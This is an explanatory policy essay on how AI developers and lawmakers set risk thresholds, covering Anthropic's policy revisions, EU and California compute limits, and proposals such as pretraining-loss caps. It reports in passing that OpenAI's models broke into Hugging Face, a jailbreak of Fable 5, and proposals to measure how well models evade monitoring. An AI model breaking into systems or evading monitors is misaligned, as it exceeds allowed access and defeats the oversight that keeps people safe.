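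In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and the postponed run can use any improvements researchers find in that time, which may explain part of the difference.

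The delay may still be worthwhile if it improves the company's security before training begins. A smaller measure in the same announcement deals more directly with AI speeding up AI research. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which gives staff time to examine the model before using it to help build its successor.

### Who can change the policy

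The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors but can't veto a revision. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but it doesn't have to give advance notice or ask for comments.

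The same two executives decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They normally tell the board and the Trust afterwards, but if their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, both bodies must approve the report. This approval requirement is the strongest internal check in the policy, and it applies to the reasoning Anthropic used to end its promise to pause.

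Since April, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has to commission a review whenever a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete report and publish their criticisms, including their view of the redactions, but they can't block a model or a new definition.

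The terms of outside review have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, though it removed nothing. For the November reviews, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether the missing evidence mattered.

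Employees are another check on Anthropic, but the July revision requires only that at least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Report. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance received it. Anthropic said its growth made it necessary to restrict the most sensitive details. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

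The Chinese news site DoNews reported that Anthropic was considering another revision, intended to preserve human control over the design of future models (Yang (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

### Counting the same beetles

Britain's pollen beetle threshold changed because researchers could not find the data behind the old one and measured buds and flowers to replace it. Anthropic's changes had other causes:

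| Change | What prompted it | How close the threshold was |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: replication becomes a checkpoint | A new judgement about the threat, with no published test | No model had crossed it |
| March 2025: research threshold split in two | Unclear link between abilities and safeguards | Anthropic gave no sign that it was close |
| February 2026: new threshold, no promise to pause alone | A forecast about competitors | Lower level hard to rule out two weeks earlier |
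| April 2026: pace of progress, not productivity | Ambiguous wording that readers had noticed | Productivity may have doubled by July |
| July 2026: a constant pace doesn't count | A case the wording had not settled | Acceleration just below two a week later |

None of these changes followed a published measurement showing that the old threshold was in the wrong place. The April and July revisions dealt with real flaws in the wording, but all three changes in 2026 came when Anthropic was close to a threshold or soon would be. This timing doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to avoid the consequences, because people examine a definition most carefully, and are likely to find its faults, when they are about to apply it. The February change is the hardest to defend this way, because it removed an obligation in response to something that had not happened.

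The beetle revision is also easier to check, because the old and new thresholds both count beetles per plant. For a thin crop, the threshold rose from 15 to 25, so any grower can see that the rule became looser. Anthropic's threshold was based first on self-copying, then on junior research work, and then on the pace of progress, and nobody can convert one of these measures into another.

Anthropic could make its revisions almost as easy to check by assessing its current models under both the old and new wording each time and publishing both results. For the July revision, Anthropic would have had to say whether it met the old definition on the day it adopted the new one.

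## Outdated compute thresholds in law and who can change them

Anthropic can change a capability threshold without giving notice. The European Union and California have written training compute thresholds into law, and these are much harder to change. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a threshold that covers the most capable models one year may miss them the next.

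### Why lawmakers count operations

A safety law has to identify dangerous models, preferably before anyone builds them. Capability tests can't do that, because testers need a finished model and their results depend on elicitation. But a developer can estimate training compute in advance. For the main training run, a common approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

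That model would be over the EU AI Act's limit of 10²⁵. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model above the limit has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as a systemic risk. All developers of general-purpose models have transparency duties, but LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) explains that stricter risk-management duties apply only to systemic-risk models. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

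The same model would be below California's limit, which is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training such a model, and a "large" one if its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and large ones must also publish a safety framework.

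Neither law connects its compute threshold to an amount of harm. SB 53 describes a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it gives no reason to expect one from a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and not from one trained with fewer.

### Leading models under the limit

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, showed how outdated California's compute limit had become. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, many of them considerably less, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits better methods. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he no longer considers compute a sufficient guide to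 what a model can do.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figures include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. So Anthropic did not get under 10²⁶ by counting only the first stage. But "most" allows for exceptions, and in a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, California's limit still covers the company's strongest models but misses many of the ones just behind them.

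Nesov's estimates also show how hard it is for outsiders to check compute. Before Kaplan's post, Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the limit, but now thinks that several of them were below the limit.

### If the compute needed falls sixfold a year

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations when a law takes effect will, after t years, take

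operations needed = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

The next table compares this with a threefold yearly gain, the figure in the example from Anthropic's own policy.

| Years after the law takes effect | Operations needed, sixfold gain | Operations needed, threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. With a sixfold annual gain in compute efficiency, a year later developers could match a model that was just over the law's limit that day using a sixth of the permitted compute. After about 15 months, a matching model would also be under the EU's limit, which is ten times lower. With a threefold annual gain, this would take about 25 months.

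These are averages across many abilities, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill may fall more slowly or more quickly than average. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs, which would still exceed the limit. But better algorithms probably contribute more to progress than added compute does. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that they account for perhaps 60% to 80% of it.

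The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that more models would cross the limit as computing became cheaper, bringing more developers under the law. Both problems can occur at once, because a small company may cross 10²⁶ operations with inefficient methods while a leading developer builds a better model with half as many.

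Whether the limit should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. It may have to rise as everyone's training runs grow if it is meant to cover only the leading developers, but it has to fall to keep covering a particular dangerous ability. The law will then apply to smaller and smaller developers as the limit falls.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a low limit for this reason. In October 2026 he said that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, with a limit of 10²⁵ operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The next month, he argued that the bill's costs would give better-funded laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that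 leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed limit. According to Kaplan's statement, the gap is less than tenfold for most of the 2026 Claude models. Sacks's concern about small companies is still reasonable, but a revenue test like California's could exempt them from most duties without exempting a large company's efficient models.

### Which duties lapse

Suppose a large developer trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations last year and now releases a more capable one that took 8 × 10²⁵. A year later, the developer matches the newer model with 8 × 10²⁴. This table divides the California duties the same way as Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*.

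| Duty | New model at 8 × 10²⁵ | New model at 8 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| California: publish a safety framework | Remains, but need not cover this model | Remains, but need not cover this model |
| California: transparency report at release | Lapses | Lapses |
| California: report critical incidents | Remains for the older model only | Remains for the older model only |
| EU: transparency duties for all general-purpose models | Remain | Remain |
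| EU: systemic-risk duties | Remain | Lapse unless the model qualifies without the presumption |

The developer still counts as a frontier developer in California because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. But the law regulates what the company does with models above the limit of 10²⁶ operations, so the company may have the fewest legal duties for its best model. A competitor that reached the same ability without starting a training run above the limit would not be a frontier developer.

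The EU's rule is less brittle because the compute limit is only a presumption. A model below 10²⁵ still counts as a systemic risk if tests show it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* gives some of the criteria, including compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data.

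The EU also counts more of the computation that goes into a model. The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes the computation used to generate synthetic data. If a developer uses a large model to write training material for a small one, at least some of the large model's computation counts towards the small model's total.

However, designating models one at a time takes staff, and LexisNexis described the Commission as under-resourced in 2025. Unlike the presumption, which applies automatically, each exception requires someone to notice the model and build a case.

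Developers may keep publishing safety reports for models below the limit, as their own policies often require. But California can't use SB 53 to penalise a company for not publishing a report that the law no longer requires.

### How each number can change

The European Commission can change the EU limit without a new law. Article 51 directs it to adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers in an existing law, when the limit no longer reflects the state of the art. The process has three steps:

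1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the act.
2. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this by another three.
3. If neither objects, the new limit takes effect.

If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of six each year, it would fall by a factor of about 2.4 over the full six months. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way, which would make the rule depend less on compute.

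The limit was still 10²⁵ in the Commission's text of the Act from 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments.

California's process is longer. An early version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed this power and required a yearly report from the Department of Technology instead. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must recommend in this report whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. To change the definitions, the legislature then has to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it.

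The first report is due by 1 January 2027. If legislators passed a new limit that autumn, and it took effect in January 2028, that would be two years after SB 53 began to apply. If compute efficiency improved sixfold each year, reaching the original level of ability would by then take one thirty-sixth of the compute, and the new limit would immediately start to become outdated too.

Legislators could instead write the law so that the limit falls by a fixed factor every year. This would avoid the wait for a new bill, but they would have to guess the factor. If the limit fell sixfold a year while the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold, the limit would be eight times too low after three years, and the law would cover many models it was not meant for.

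The department also has to weigh the practical matters listed in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*: whether developers can find out before training that the law will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Capability tests would stay useful longer than a compute limit, but they would be more complicated to define and would make it harder for developers to know before training whether the law applies. This may be why lawmakers have kept the compute limit despite its faults.

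California has begun to consider broader changes. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its models broke into Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). The compute threshold stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature amends the definition.

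### Limits on pretraining loss

Kaplan's post was a response to a November 2026 proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for a different kind of limit, based on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Better pretraining methods make a compute limit outdated, but they would not do the same to a limit on pretraining loss, because a more efficient method also lowers the loss. However, pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, against 149 for o3. Companies also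 measure loss on different text, so their figures are hard to compare.

Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic proposes combining tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. This would cover more of the danger, but it would also require the judgement and uncertain testing that lawmakers avoided by counting operations.

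### An industry standards body or a government veto

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that it would operate without government oversight and that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. The body could settle differences between the companies, such as which baseline to use when measuring added risk, and revise its standards faster than a legislature. But the companies would control the standards and also bear the burden of stricter ones, and a shared threshold could end up as lenient as the least cautious company wants.

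OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power the government should have over model releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal of that name, notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, in June 2026, is similar to aircraft certification in that the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests. The commentary also says that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including definitions of the thresholds, does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to do much of the work.

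Anthropic's proposal combines a compute threshold of 10²⁵ with revenue and spending tests, and would punish violations with fines tied to a company's global revenue (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Developers would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months after the rules take effect. To stop them from choosing the most lenient one, Anthropic wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also says Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strict.

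By November the company wanted more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for federal legislation that would put evaluators inside companies and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

The American government has already intervened without such a law. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models after learning of a jailbreak in the newly released Fable 5. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order shows that a government can act within days, but it applied to every foreign user, whether or not they had misused anything. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for both a blocking power and safeguards against its misuse.

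### Should developers set their own thresholds?

The best argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that they know their models best. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes a dilemma for lawmakers. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but harm may occur while they wait for better evidence. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose it, so that government bodies can check their claims and legislators can learn what works. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

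Developers can also correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, while California's law has kept its threshold of 10²⁶ operations even as many leading models have fallen below it. A company can also set a threshold for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, whereas a count of operations doesn't distinguish dangerous abilities from harmless ones.

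But a company that can change its thresholds quickly can also loosen good ones, and it loses money when a threshold delays a release. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues firmly rejected leaving thresholds to companies alone and leaned against leaving them to governments alone.

Developers' expertise is a good reason for them to propose thresholds and design the tests. It is a much weaker reason for them to decide alone that a model has passed, or to change a threshold when a model approaches it. An outside body could approve those decisions without writing the tests, but its approval would add little except delay unless it had enough technical staff and access to the evidence.

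### Advice and quarantine

Extension services can't make soybean growers wait for 250 aphids per plant before spraying, but they rarely need to, because a grower who ignores the threshold pays for the wasted spray or the lost beans. Resistance also affects the neighbours, however. The entomologists who set the threshold don't lose a sale when growers don't spray. An AI developer's voluntary threshold is also advisory, but the developer sets it for itself, and most of the danger falls on others.

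California makes its fruit fly quarantines binding because one infested garden can threaten orchards across the state. The case for binding AI thresholds is similar, but SB 53's trigger of 10²⁶ training operations is weaker. State staff set the fly traps and identify what they catch, whereas outsiders' estimates of a model's training compute have been wrong by a factor of three or more. Two Medflies found close together are also as good a sign of possible breeding as they were twenty years ago, while 10²⁶ operations can train a more capable model every year.

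The California Department of Food and Agriculture (CDFA) sets the two-fly trigger in state regulations and can amend it through its own rule-making, while the Department of Technology can only recommend a new compute limit to the legislature, which must then make the change.
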